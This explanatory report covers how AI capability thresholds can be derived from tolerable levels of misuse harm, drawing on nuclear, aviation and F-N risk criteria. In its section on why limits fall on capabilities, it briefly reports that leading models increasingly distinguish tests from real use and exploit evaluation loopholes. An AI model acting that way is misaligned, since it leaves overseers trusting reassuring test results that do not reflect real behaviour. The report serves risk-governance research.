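# Deriving AI capability thresholds from acceptable levels of societal risk

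## The idea of working backward from tolerable harm

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties the safeguards around a company's AI models to what those models can do. All three frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability beyond which the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Companies have mostly set these thresholds by asking which abilities could lead to large-scale harm. A few researchers propose a more exacting method. They start from an amount of harm that society would tolerate, model how criminals or terrorists would cause harm with an AI system, and work back to the level of ability at which the modelled harm exceeds that amount.

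### Terms

In this literature, risk means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take that definition from international safety standards. For example, a one-in-a-hundred chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people is a risk, and multiplying the two numbers gives ten expected deaths per year. Some authors define risk as this product. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and monitoring AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from an AI system's behaviour over a stated period. It also treats risk as changing with the conditions of deployment. The same model may pose a small risk behind a monitored service and a larger one once anybody can download it and remove its safeguards.

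A risk threshold is a limit in these same terms. Koessler and colleagues give a template in which an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. US aviation rules set an actual threshold, requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once per billion flight hours. The tolerable level, T, is the amount of risk a decision-maker will accept, such as 60 extra expected deaths per year.

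A capability threshold describes what a model can do, not the deaths or financial losses that could result. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, defines one using a randomised trial. A model crosses the threshold if access to AI lets an additional 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering complete a set laboratory task within three months. The trial shows whether a model has crossed the threshold, but estimating how many extra deaths per year that result implies requires a risk model.

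A risk model is a set of linked estimates that leads from attackers and model capabilities to expected harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sketches one for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this model, moderately resourced groups use AI to collect the email addresses of small firms, write the malware and compose convincing phishing messages. Each step takes less expertise and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and small firms lose more money. Estimating a number for every link in that chain would make the model quantitative.

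Uplift is the part of an attacker's gain that is due to AI. If 10 percent of attempts succeed without a model and 15 percent with it, the uplift in success is five percentage points. Marginal risk is the overall risk of harm with the AI system minus the risk in a stated baseline without it. If ransomware cost firms $10 billion a year in the baseline and $11 billion with the model on the market, the marginal risk would be $1 billion a year.

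### Why the limit falls on capabilities

A company decides whether to release a model before anyone outside has misused it, so it has no harm to measure yet. But it can test what the model does by running benchmarks, hiring specialists to attempt misuse, or giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, starts with threat modelling, which identifies plausible ways a model's abilities could lead to harm and helps set the thresholds. The company then designs evaluations that detect when a system is approaching those thresholds.

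Many of the factors that turn a model's capabilities into harm lie outside the laboratory. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious actors, their skill, their willingness to use the model and how well society has prepared. There have been few past incidents. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence about attackers and vulnerabilities. A capability threshold lets a company act on the part of the risk it can observe.

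Capability is only a proxy for risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, call it an imperfect one because a benchmark score leaves out who the attackers are, whom they target and how several abilities combine. Testing has also become harder. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a reassuring result may partly be an artifact of the test. The case for capability tests is therefore that they are less uncertain than estimates of harm and are available on the day of the decision.

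### Direct and indirect use of a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a risk threshold. In direct use, a company about to start a large training run or release a model estimates the risk of that step and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Most other industries use risk thresholds this way, and it requires a new risk estimate for every major decision.

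In indirect use, the company or a regulator does the reasoning in advance and records the result as a capability threshold. The company then only needs to test each new model's capabilities. The authors find this less common elsewhere, though US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to judge which requirements power plants need. They recommend the indirect route as the main one for AI, but caution that risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle a threshold by themselves.

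The indirect route has three steps:

1. Fix the tolerable level of risk.
2. Build a risk model that connects AI capabilities to that kind of harm.
3. Find the capabilities at which the modelled risk would exceed the tolerable level.

A tolerable level of harm means little as a number without a scope. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making a risk threshold specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. That means naming the type of harm, the scenarios, the period and the territory. Koessler and colleagues cite an example from rocket launches that shows why the scenarios matter. The US space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million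 for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI developer who compared the estimated risk from ransomware alone with a limit meant for all misuse would be far too lenient. A period of twelve months fits the business year, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, and harm that occurred after the period ended would go uncounted.

A risk model would ideally contain every pathway from a capability to harm. Nobody can build that for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios. Even a partial model accounts for how likely harm is. They found that companies mostly left likelihood out in 2024 and asked only whether a capability could cause a catastrophe. Thresholds set without considering likelihood can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

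A company can look for the capability threshold using the risk model, data on near misses and small-scale harm, and sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. The threshold is the capability level at which risk would exceed T unless the company adds safeguards. Crossing it need not end a release, but the company must add safeguards that bring the modelled risk back below T.

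### The basic equation

For misuse, the risk model comes down to a product of four factors:

*expected harm per year = capable actors × attempt rate × probability of success × harm per success*

Capable actors are the people or groups who could mount the attack. The attempt rate is the share of them who try in a given year, or the number of tries each one makes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four parts in its models and measures the harm of cyberattacks in dollars.

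Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people could carry out a certain attack and one in a thousand tries each year, which gives one attempt a year. If a tenth of attempts succeed and a success kills 500 people, the expected toll is 1 × 0.1 × 500 = 50 deaths per year. Now a new AI model doubles the number of capable people and raises the chance of success to 15 percent. The expected toll becomes 2 × 0.15 × 500 = 150 deaths per year, so the marginal risk is 100 deaths per year. The larger pool of attackers alone would have added 50 deaths, and the higher chance of success alone would have added 25. Together they add more than 75 because the factors multiply, so a developer who assesses each kind of help separately and adds the results will underestimate the total.

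AI can act on any of the four factors, and the evidence for each comes from a different place.

| Factor | How AI could raise it | Where evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Attacks take less skill or money, so more people could mount one | Counts of people by training and wealth; trials of what novices can do with AI |
| Attempt rate | Attacks become quicker to launch and repeat, or come to mind more readily | Records of past attacks, intelligence, expert judgment |
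| Probability of success | Attackers get help at the steps where they now fail | Capability tests and controlled trials |
| Harm per success | Attackers reach larger or better-defended targets, or cause worse damage | Losses from past attacks and disasters, expert judgment |

A capability test bears most directly on the probability of success, but it can also inform the count of capable actors, depending on how the modeller arranges the terms. Righetti first multiplies the number of people with relevant training by the share who could do the laboratory work and the share who could also manage the practical side of an attack, so his model represents help from AI as an increase in the number of capable people. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues instead represent help with each stage of an attack as a higher chance of completing that stage. Either arrangement works as long as the model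 does not count the same gain twice.

Even a well-run trial covers only part of the factor. Righetti separates laboratory success from operational success because a person who succeeds in a trial, with equipment at hand and no police to avoid, may still fail outside it. Testing a model also cannot show how many people want to commit mass murder. Righetti rates the evidence on that as low, since experts disagree and national security agencies may hold the best data.

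A capability test misses more when more of the extra risk comes through the other factors, and in cyber offence that share may be large. Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios and found that AI increased the number of attackers, attempts and successes, as well as the damage, and that no single factor dominated the rise in risk. They distinguish efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack works), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (bigger or better-defended victims). Their figures come largely from estimates by experts and by language models standing in for experts, and they advise against using the exact values for decisions. If the pattern holds, a threshold based only on whether attacks succeed would miss the harm from a model that merely makes ordinary attacks easy to repeat.

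Working backward uses the same equation with a different unknown. The analyst sets the left-hand side to the baseline harm plus the tolerable increase, fills in the factors that tests cannot capture, and solves for the success rate, which a capability test can measure.

### Absolute increases and the choice of baseline

Tests tend to report uplift as a ratio, such as twice as many people finishing the task or a success rate that rose by half. T is an amount of harm, so comparing a ratio with T requires an estimate of the baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. If one cause kills a million people a year and another kills ten, a 5 percent rise adds 50,000 deaths a year to the first and one death every two years to the second. In the round-number example above, AI tripled the risk,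 which added 100 deaths a year to a baseline of 50. If the baseline had been half a death a year, tripling it would have added one death a year. A policy against "doubling the risk" would therefore stop a model that adds almost no deaths to a rare threat and allow one that adds thousands to a common threat.

Someone also has to choose the baseline. Murray and colleagues start from attackers who use little or no AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* compares a new model with existing tools and other companies' models, on the grounds that a model that only reproduces cheap, accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. Both baselines are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

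With a moving baseline, total harm can exceed T even if every release passes. Suppose T is 25 extra deaths per year and five successive models each add 20 compared with the one before. Every release passes, but by the fifth there are 100 more deaths a year than there would be without any of the models, four times the tolerated amount. Koessler and colleagues raise a related worry that if the baseline includes systems rivals are expected to launch, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed no-AI baseline prevents this accumulation, but it attributes to a company harm that attackers could have done anyway with a competitor's product. It also becomes harder to estimate as attackers take up AI, because fewer attacks remain that show what they would manage without it.

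### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, around the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More organisations joined later. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Signatories must explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. If no safeguard can keep a model's risk below a threshold, they promise not to develop or deploy it at all. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI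 risks*.

The text lets signatories define thresholds through model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so a company can keep its promise without stating a tolerable level of harm. OpenAI's framework specifies a severity but no likelihood. It counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm.

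## How nuclear and aviation regulators turn safety goals into engineering targets

For decades, US nuclear and aviation regulators have started from a tolerable level of risk to the public and derived numerical targets that engineers can check a design against. These are surrogate targets, chosen so that a design that meets them should also satisfy the higher-level safety goal. An AI capability threshold derived from a tolerable level of misuse would also be a surrogate target, so the nuclear and aviation cases show what deriving one requires.

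### The nuclear safety goals

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, without defining the term. Engineers designed plants to withstand pessimistic hypothetical accidents, but nobody could say how much risk remained. That changed in 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published the Reactor Safety Study. It contained the first method for calculating the risk of a light-water reactor, the common type cooled by ordinary water. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged it to set numerical goals, and drafted a trial set the next year. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, follows the goals from that draft into policy. The commission held two workshops, published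 a proposal in 1982, adopted a revised version for a two-year trial in 1983 and issued its final policy statement in August 1986.

The statement begins with two qualitative goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The commission then set numerical limits for "significant". Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt death people already face from other accidents, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to their existing risk of dying of cancer.

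White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, reconstructs the arithmetic. The NRC has historically taken the yearly risk of accidental death as 5×10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000, and the yearly risk of fatal cancer as 2×10⁻³, or one in 500. Hence:

*limit on prompt death = 0.001 × 5×10⁻⁴ = 5×10⁻⁷ per year*

*limit on cancer death = 0.001 × 2×10⁻³ = 2×10⁻⁶ per year*

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals say that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. This works out to one prompt death per two million people per year and one cancer death per 500,000. The commission judged 0.1 percent low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about it, but added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant.

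The limits are fractions of other risks, so they change when those risks change. White shows that the US rate of accidental death rose to 6.8×10⁻⁴ by 2022, largely because more people died of drug overdoses. Recalculating the prompt-death limit from that figure would loosen it by more than a third, even though reactors had not become safer and people living near them had not become more willing to accept risk. White doubts that overdoses belong among the accidents to which the public is "generally exposed". The cancer death rate fell from 2×10⁻³ in 1999 to 1.4×10⁻³ in 2022, which would tighten the cancer-death limit. That rate also varies between states, from 1.16×10⁻³ in Utah to 1.78×10⁻³ in Mississippi, so a limit based on the national average allows more than 0.1 percent extra risk in Utah and less in Mississippi.

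The commission also had to decide whose risk to average. For prompt deaths it chose people within one mile of the site boundary. For cancer it first proposed everyone within 50 miles, then reduced the distance to 10 because most of the significant exposure would occur there. A wider circle makes the limit less strict, because it includes many people who would receive little radiation and so lowers the average. Both limits restrict the average neighbour's risk, however many neighbours there are, so they do not cap the total number of deaths.

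### From deaths to core damage

Operators cannot directly measure the yearly chance that a neighbour will die in a reactor accident, so analysts estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks the accident down into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of power from the grid, and work out which safety systems would then have to fail before the core overheats. They assign a probability to each failure, using operating records where they exist. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail one time in a thousand, and operators then fail to restore cooling one time in ten. This sequence would damage the core 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5×10⁻⁶ times a year. The sum over all such sequences is the core damage frequency.

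The multiplication gives the wrong result if the analysts overlook a common cause of failure. A flood might cut the grid connection and disable the generators at the same time, and then the one-in-a-thousand figure does not apply.

A Level 1 assessment stops at core damage. Level 2 also estimates how much radioactive material would escape from the plant, and Level 3 estimates the doses that people outside would receive. Only a Level 3 assessment yields a number to compare with the health limits, and White notes that keeping such an assessment up to date for every plant may be impractical. The NRC therefore looked for a target earlier in the accident sequence.

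The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first attempt to set an engineering target failed. Its 1986 policy statement proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), but it didn't define "large". Staff spent several years trying to define it. In 1990 the commission believed the target was within a factor of ten of the health limits. By 1993 the staff had concluded that, at one in a million, any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than those limits, and the commission let them stop.

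The advisory committee had foreseen this kind of error when it set criteria for subordinate targets. Each target should be consistent with the level above it, but not so conservative that it amounts to a new policy. It should also be simpler than that level, give a basis for ensuring that plants meet the goals, apply broadly across plants, make sense to the public and fit the way analysts already assess risk. The large-release target required a far lower level of risk than the goals allowed, although nobody had decided to make the policy stricter.

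In 1997 the staff settled on two surrogates:

- a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 10,000
- a large early release frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 100,000

An early release is one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. The staff estimated from existing risk assessments that an early release frequency of 10⁻⁵ was needed to meet the prompt-death limit without undue conservatism. Dividing the limit of 5×10⁻⁷ by this frequency gives 0.05, so at a site with one reactor, the target meets the limit if an early release would kill the average person within a mile with a probability of no more than 5 percent. For cancer, dividing the limit of 2×10⁻⁶ by the core damage target of 10⁻⁴ gives 0.02, so core damage must carry no more than a 2 percent chance of a fatal cancer for the average person within ten miles. White traces the consequence estimates to a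 Level 3 assessment of a single plant, the Surry Nuclear Power Station, and stresses that they are tied to the design of large light-water reactors. Other types of reactor would need their own estimates.

Having two surrogates also guards against an error in either. The advisory committee argued for separate targets for preventing core damage and containing it, so that a plant could not pair excellent core protection with marginal containment. It wanted at most one in ten core-damage accidents to breach the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. A plant that just meets that condition and the 10⁻⁴ target would average one containment failure every 100,000 years.

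### How the NRC uses the numbers

Operators often want to change a plant's licensed conditions, for instance by testing a pump less often. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC circulated in draft in 1997, explains how to support such a request with risk estimates. NRC staff compare the request with the surrogates rather than directly with the health limits. A plant above 10⁻⁴ for core damage or 10⁻⁵ for early release should propose only changes that reduce that frequency or leave it the same. Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ for early release, managers examine the request more closely. The estimated increase from the change matters as well as the plant's total risk, much as marginal risk matters alongside overall risk in the AI literature.

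The NRC has repeatedly declined to base licensing decisions on numerical risk estimates alone. In 1990 the commission noted that a sample of plants did better than its health limits required, but said the estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. In 2023 its staff proposed making the health limits binding in Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, but the commissioners rejected the idea. Under the final rule of 2026, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026), and the NRC must find those measures acceptable (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). The rule also sets a fixed limit on the radiation dose near the plant in the accidents that designers must plan for.

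White supports an overall risk measure but opposes relying on it alone, because licensing would then be subject to all the uncertainty in the estimate. Koessler and colleagues are cautious about AI risk thresholds for the same reason.

### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the aviation limit of one in a billion flight hours in an advisory circular, AC 25.1309. The limit applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. The usual derivation takes three steps:

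1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours (10⁻⁶).
2. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's own systems, so new designs should have no more than one such accident per ten million hours (10⁻⁷).
3. An aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that would be catastrophic, so an equal share for each is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The aviation derivation starts from an accident rate that the public already lived with, just as the NRC started from existing risks of death. Its figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions is a round assumption. If a new design had 300, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the derivation allows, even though each condition would pass its own check.

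Flight tests cannot confirm a rate this low, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the redundancy in the design. If each of two independent units fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. As in a reactor, this result holds only if the units fail independently.

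The limit applies per flight hour, so the yearly number of accidents grows with the amount of flying. A fleet that flies 30 million hours a year, with all 100 failure conditions at the limit, would average three accidents a year from system failures. If it flew twice as much, it would average six, and every aircraft would still comply. A tolerable level of AI misuse set in deaths per year doesn't rise with use, so a capability limit derived from it would have to tighten if more attackers used the model.

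### Dividing a total among scenarios

Equal shares are easy to administer, but they are wasteful when some hazards are much harder to reduce than others. For rocket launches, the US replaced separate limits of 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards with a single limit of 100 per million (10⁻⁴) on their total. A launch with 50 expected casualties per million launches from debris, 5 from toxic release and 5 from blast would have failed the old debris limit, although its total of 60 was well below the 90 that the three limits allowed together. It passes under the single limit. Launch operators can now accept more of one hazard in exchange for less of another, but they have to estimate all three and add them up before they know whether a launch complies.

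The nuclear advisory committee took a middle course in 1985, supporting the principle that no single issue or type of accident should account for more than about 10 percent of any numerical objective. Under the core damage target of 10⁻⁴, a single issue could therefore contribute at most about 10⁻⁵. The rule does not require exactly ten issues, and it leaves some of the total for accidents analysts have not thought of. It is probably the best suited of the three methods to AI misuse, because nobody has a complete list of misuse scenarios. A developer could cap ransomware's share of the total risk, for example, without knowing how many other kinds of attack will contribute to the rest.

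### Where the targets fell short

How well a surrogate target protects the public depends on the accuracy of the estimate that engineers compare with it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same Westinghouse design and the same owner. The original calculations made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as at Sequoyah, but after some recalculation it was only twice as likely. A change of that size, more than sixfold, could move a plant's estimate from 3×10⁻⁵ to about 2×10⁻⁴, across the core damage target. The group also says that a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric proved much less reliable in practice than calculated. It selected these examples to criticise the NRC's reliance on risk assessments, so they do not show how common such errors are. The advisory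 committee also doubted risk estimates in 1987, when it wrote of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk".

The NRC deals with uncertainty in risk estimates partly by using the mean, which gives weight to the chance that a risk is much higher than its most likely value. It also relies on defence in depth, the practice of putting several barriers between the fuel and the public.

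The NRC's goals also cover only deaths, so a plant can meet every target and still cause a disaster of another kind. NRC staff wrote in 1997 that the Chernobyl accident had shown that land contamination is a major harm to society, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal for it because they could not predict contamination well enough. After the Fukushima accident reopened the question in 2011, the commission chose in 2013 to update its guidance on costs and benefits instead of adding a safety goal. Likewise, if a tolerable level for AI misuse counted only deaths, a model used to empty thousands of bank accounts could still meet it.

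### Which conditions hold for AI misuse

Reactor and aircraft engineers can estimate the probability of disasters that have rarely or never happened because they have data on the parts. In a risk model of AI misuse, the stages of an attack correspond to the parts. Evaluators can run an AI model on a stage many times and measure how often it succeeds by itself. They have much poorer data on the people who use the model and on stages that nobody can safely rehearse.

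The engineers also know the boundaries of the system. A reactor has a fixed design and site, and the people at greatest risk live within a few miles. A general-purpose AI model has no such boundaries, since users can connect it to new tools after testing ends and the people it harms may live anywhere. The NRC limits a person's risk of prompt death to 5×10⁻⁷ a year. If an AI system added that much risk for each of some 340 million Americans, it would cause an expected 170 deaths a year. The same limit allows far less than one expected death a year among the few thousand people around a reactor.

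Inspection lets regulators correct their estimates after a plant or aircraft enters service. Operators and airlines report faults, and the NRC can order extra measures when new information reveals a hazard. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can similarly watch for misuse and restrict access. Once it publishes the model's weights (the files needed to run a copy), it can no longer do either.

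The hardest difference to overcome is that attackers adapt. They choose when to strike, look for the weakest point, and switch routes when one is blocked, whereas repairing a pump does not make the valve next to it more likely to break. Removing one of ten equally likely causes of an accident prevents a tenth of the accidents, but blocking one of ten equally good attack routes may prevent almost no attacks. Redundancy is also less effective, because someone who has learned to defeat one safeguard may know how to defeat the next.

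At an AI Action Summit session held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed with AI developers and officials how their industries compare with AI. According to OECD.AI's account, participants warned that frontier AI systems are new and keep changing, that few incidents are on record, and that the risks of general-purpose systems are hard to assess. They also cautioned against using one standard for every domain, since cybercrime is an established problem and the risks of autonomous AI are more novel. Others replied that the nuclear industry was still new when it began to discuss thresholds.

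The history partly supports that reply. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a numerical criterion linking the frequency of accidents to their size, eight years before the Reactor Safety Study offered a way to calculate the risk. The advisory committee asked for numerical goals in 1979 while accepting that engineering judgment would often be the only or main basis for a decision. So a regulator can state a goal before anyone can estimate the risk well. The NRC staff did not propose its surrogates until 22 years after the Reactor Safety Study, when most operating plants already had their own risk assessments.

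Even with those assessments, the NRC never extended the method to deliberate attacks. Its 1983 policy left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because the commission had no basis for measuring those risks. It instead promised to do whatever was necessary to keep them very low.

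## Limiting expected deaths or limiting the chance of a catastrophe

Anyone who wants a numerical limit on AI misuse must first decide what it will measure. An expected-deaths limit caps the sum of all possible death tolls, each multiplied by its yearly probability. A tail criterion caps the yearly chance of an event of at least a stated size. For example, a regulator might allow a model to add at most 25 expected deaths a year, or at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people or more.

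Suppose a frequent threat has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 100 people, and a rare threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million. Each causes 10 expected deaths a year (0.1 × 100 and 0.00001 × 1,000,000), so both are below the limit of 25. Under the tail criterion, the frequent threat passes because it never kills as many as 1,000 people, and the rare threat fails because its probability is ten times the cap. Over 50 years, the frequent threat would cause about five attacks and 500 deaths, while the rare threat would have a 0.05 percent chance of causing even one attack.

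### Reading an F-N curve

A tail criterion can limit the likelihood of events of several sizes at once. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators who limit deaths seem to prefer several pairs of likelihood and severity to a single pair. Regulators often show these limits on an F-N diagram. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic.

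A hypothetical chemical plant has three possible accidents: a fire that kills 5 people once in 100 years, an explosion that kills 50 once in 1,000 years, and a toxic release that kills 500 once in 50,000 years. The frequency of events with 5 or more deaths is 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.00002 = 0.01102 a year. For 50 or more deaths it is 0.00102, and for 500 or more it is 0.00002. The plant's F-N curve steps down through these values. A regulator draws a limit line on the same diagram, and the plant passes only if no part of its curve rises above the line.

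The usual formula for the line, given in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook, is:

*F(n) ≤ C / n^α*

C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. If α is 1, the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, and the textbook calls the limit risk neutral. If α is 2, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold, and the limit is risk averse. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on a risk-neutral line. The frequent and rare threats above both lie on the line F = 10/n. On a line with α = 2 drawn through the frequent threat, an attack that kills a million would be permitted only once in a billion years, and the rare threat would exceed that limit by a factor of 10,000.

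"Neutral" describes single points on the line better than a whole curve. The expected deaths per year equal the sum of an F-N curve's heights at one death, two deaths, three deaths and so on, because this sum counts an event that kills n people n times. A plant whose curve followed the line 0.01/n up to 1,000 deaths would cause about 0.075 expected deaths a year, or about 0.14 if the curve continued to a million deaths. A limit with α = 1 therefore allows more expected deaths the further the curve extends. Along 0.01/n², the total is about 0.016 in both cases, and nearly all of it comes from small accidents.

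### Limits in use

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary chemical plant would exceed this limit, since its frequency for such accidents is about 1 in 980 a year, almost entirely because of the explosion. The fire causes just as many expected deaths, 0.05 a year, but does not count towards the limit.

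HSE took the figure from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to local people, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE cautions that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. AI misuse differs from an industrial installation much more than either of those does.

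The criterion fixes only one point, so the limit for larger accidents depends on the slope. With α = 1, an accident that kills 1,000 people could happen at most once in 100,000 years. With α = 2, the limit would be once in two million years.

HSE also limits the risk to each person. For a member of the public, it treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Like the NRC's health limits, HSE's individual limits do not cap the total number of deaths, and HSE acknowledges that low average risks can add up to a total that society will not accept.

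Despite this, HSE has not made its limit on large accidents a strict rule. It describes its criteria as guidelines. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, says the policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, the risk of many people dying in one event. HSE expects operators to take cheap measures voluntarily.

Other regulators have set very different limits. The formulas used for this table come from the US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Sandia National Laboratories. Each row gives the highest yearly frequency that the regulator or standard tolerates.

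| Limit | Formula | 10 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | 10⁻¹/N | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | 10⁻³/N | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| US standard for liquefied natural gas plants | 10⁻³/N | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Belgium, fixed installations | 10⁻²/N² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Netherlands, fixed installations | 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Switzerland, installations and road tunnels | 10⁻³/N² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

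Hong Kong and Belgium set the same limit for accidents that kill ten people, but at 1,000 deaths Belgium's limit is 100 times stricter. Opinions also differ on what a given slope expresses. According to the survey, experts typically regard α = 1 as neutral, but the International Maritime Organization recommends the same slope to reflect an aversion to large accidents.

Many countries also set a lower line, below which a risk needs no further reduction. Koessler and colleagues, citing this survey, report that the acceptable frequency for 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ a year in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ in Switzerland. The Swiss figure matches the survey's formula of 10⁻⁵/N², but the British formula, 10⁻⁴/N, gives 10⁻⁷, so the gap between the two countries appears to be a factor of 10,000 rather than 100,000.

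Part of the gap arises because the British criterion covers a community near a road, railway or port, while the Swiss one covers a single installation or 100 metres of road tunnel. A ten-kilometre tunnel has 100 such sections, so if each carried the maximum allowed risk, the whole tunnel would carry 100 times the Swiss limit. For this reason, the survey recommends judging a rail route by its total risk. The same problem arises when an AI limit applies to each model separately.

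### Why F-N limits can be inconsistent

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that F-N limits can lead to unreasonable conclusions and are inconsistent. Both problems arise because the verdict depends only on the point where a curve comes closest to the limit or crosses it.

The limit F = 0.01/n extends HSE's point with α = 1. At 100 deaths, it allows a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. A site fails if its only possible accident would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year, which amounts to 0.011 expected deaths a year. Another site has possible accidents that would kill 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, and its curve touches the limit at each of those sizes. It passes despite causing about 0.037 expected deaths a year, more than three times as many.

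The inconsistency appears when a regulator compares two designs for a plant. With small tanks, an accident could kill 100 people at a frequency of 90 in a million a year, which is 90 percent of the limit for accidents of that size. With one large tank, an accident could kill 1,000 people at a frequency of 8 in a million a year, which is 80 percent of the limit for that size, so the large tank looks safer. If both designs also need the same jetty, which has a yearly chance of 3 in a million of an accident that kills 1,000, the small tanks still pass, at 93 percent of the limit. The large tank fails, because the combined frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 is now 11 in a million and the limit is 10. The jetty adds the same danger to each design but reverses their order. Expected deaths are slightly lower for the large tank with or without the jetty.

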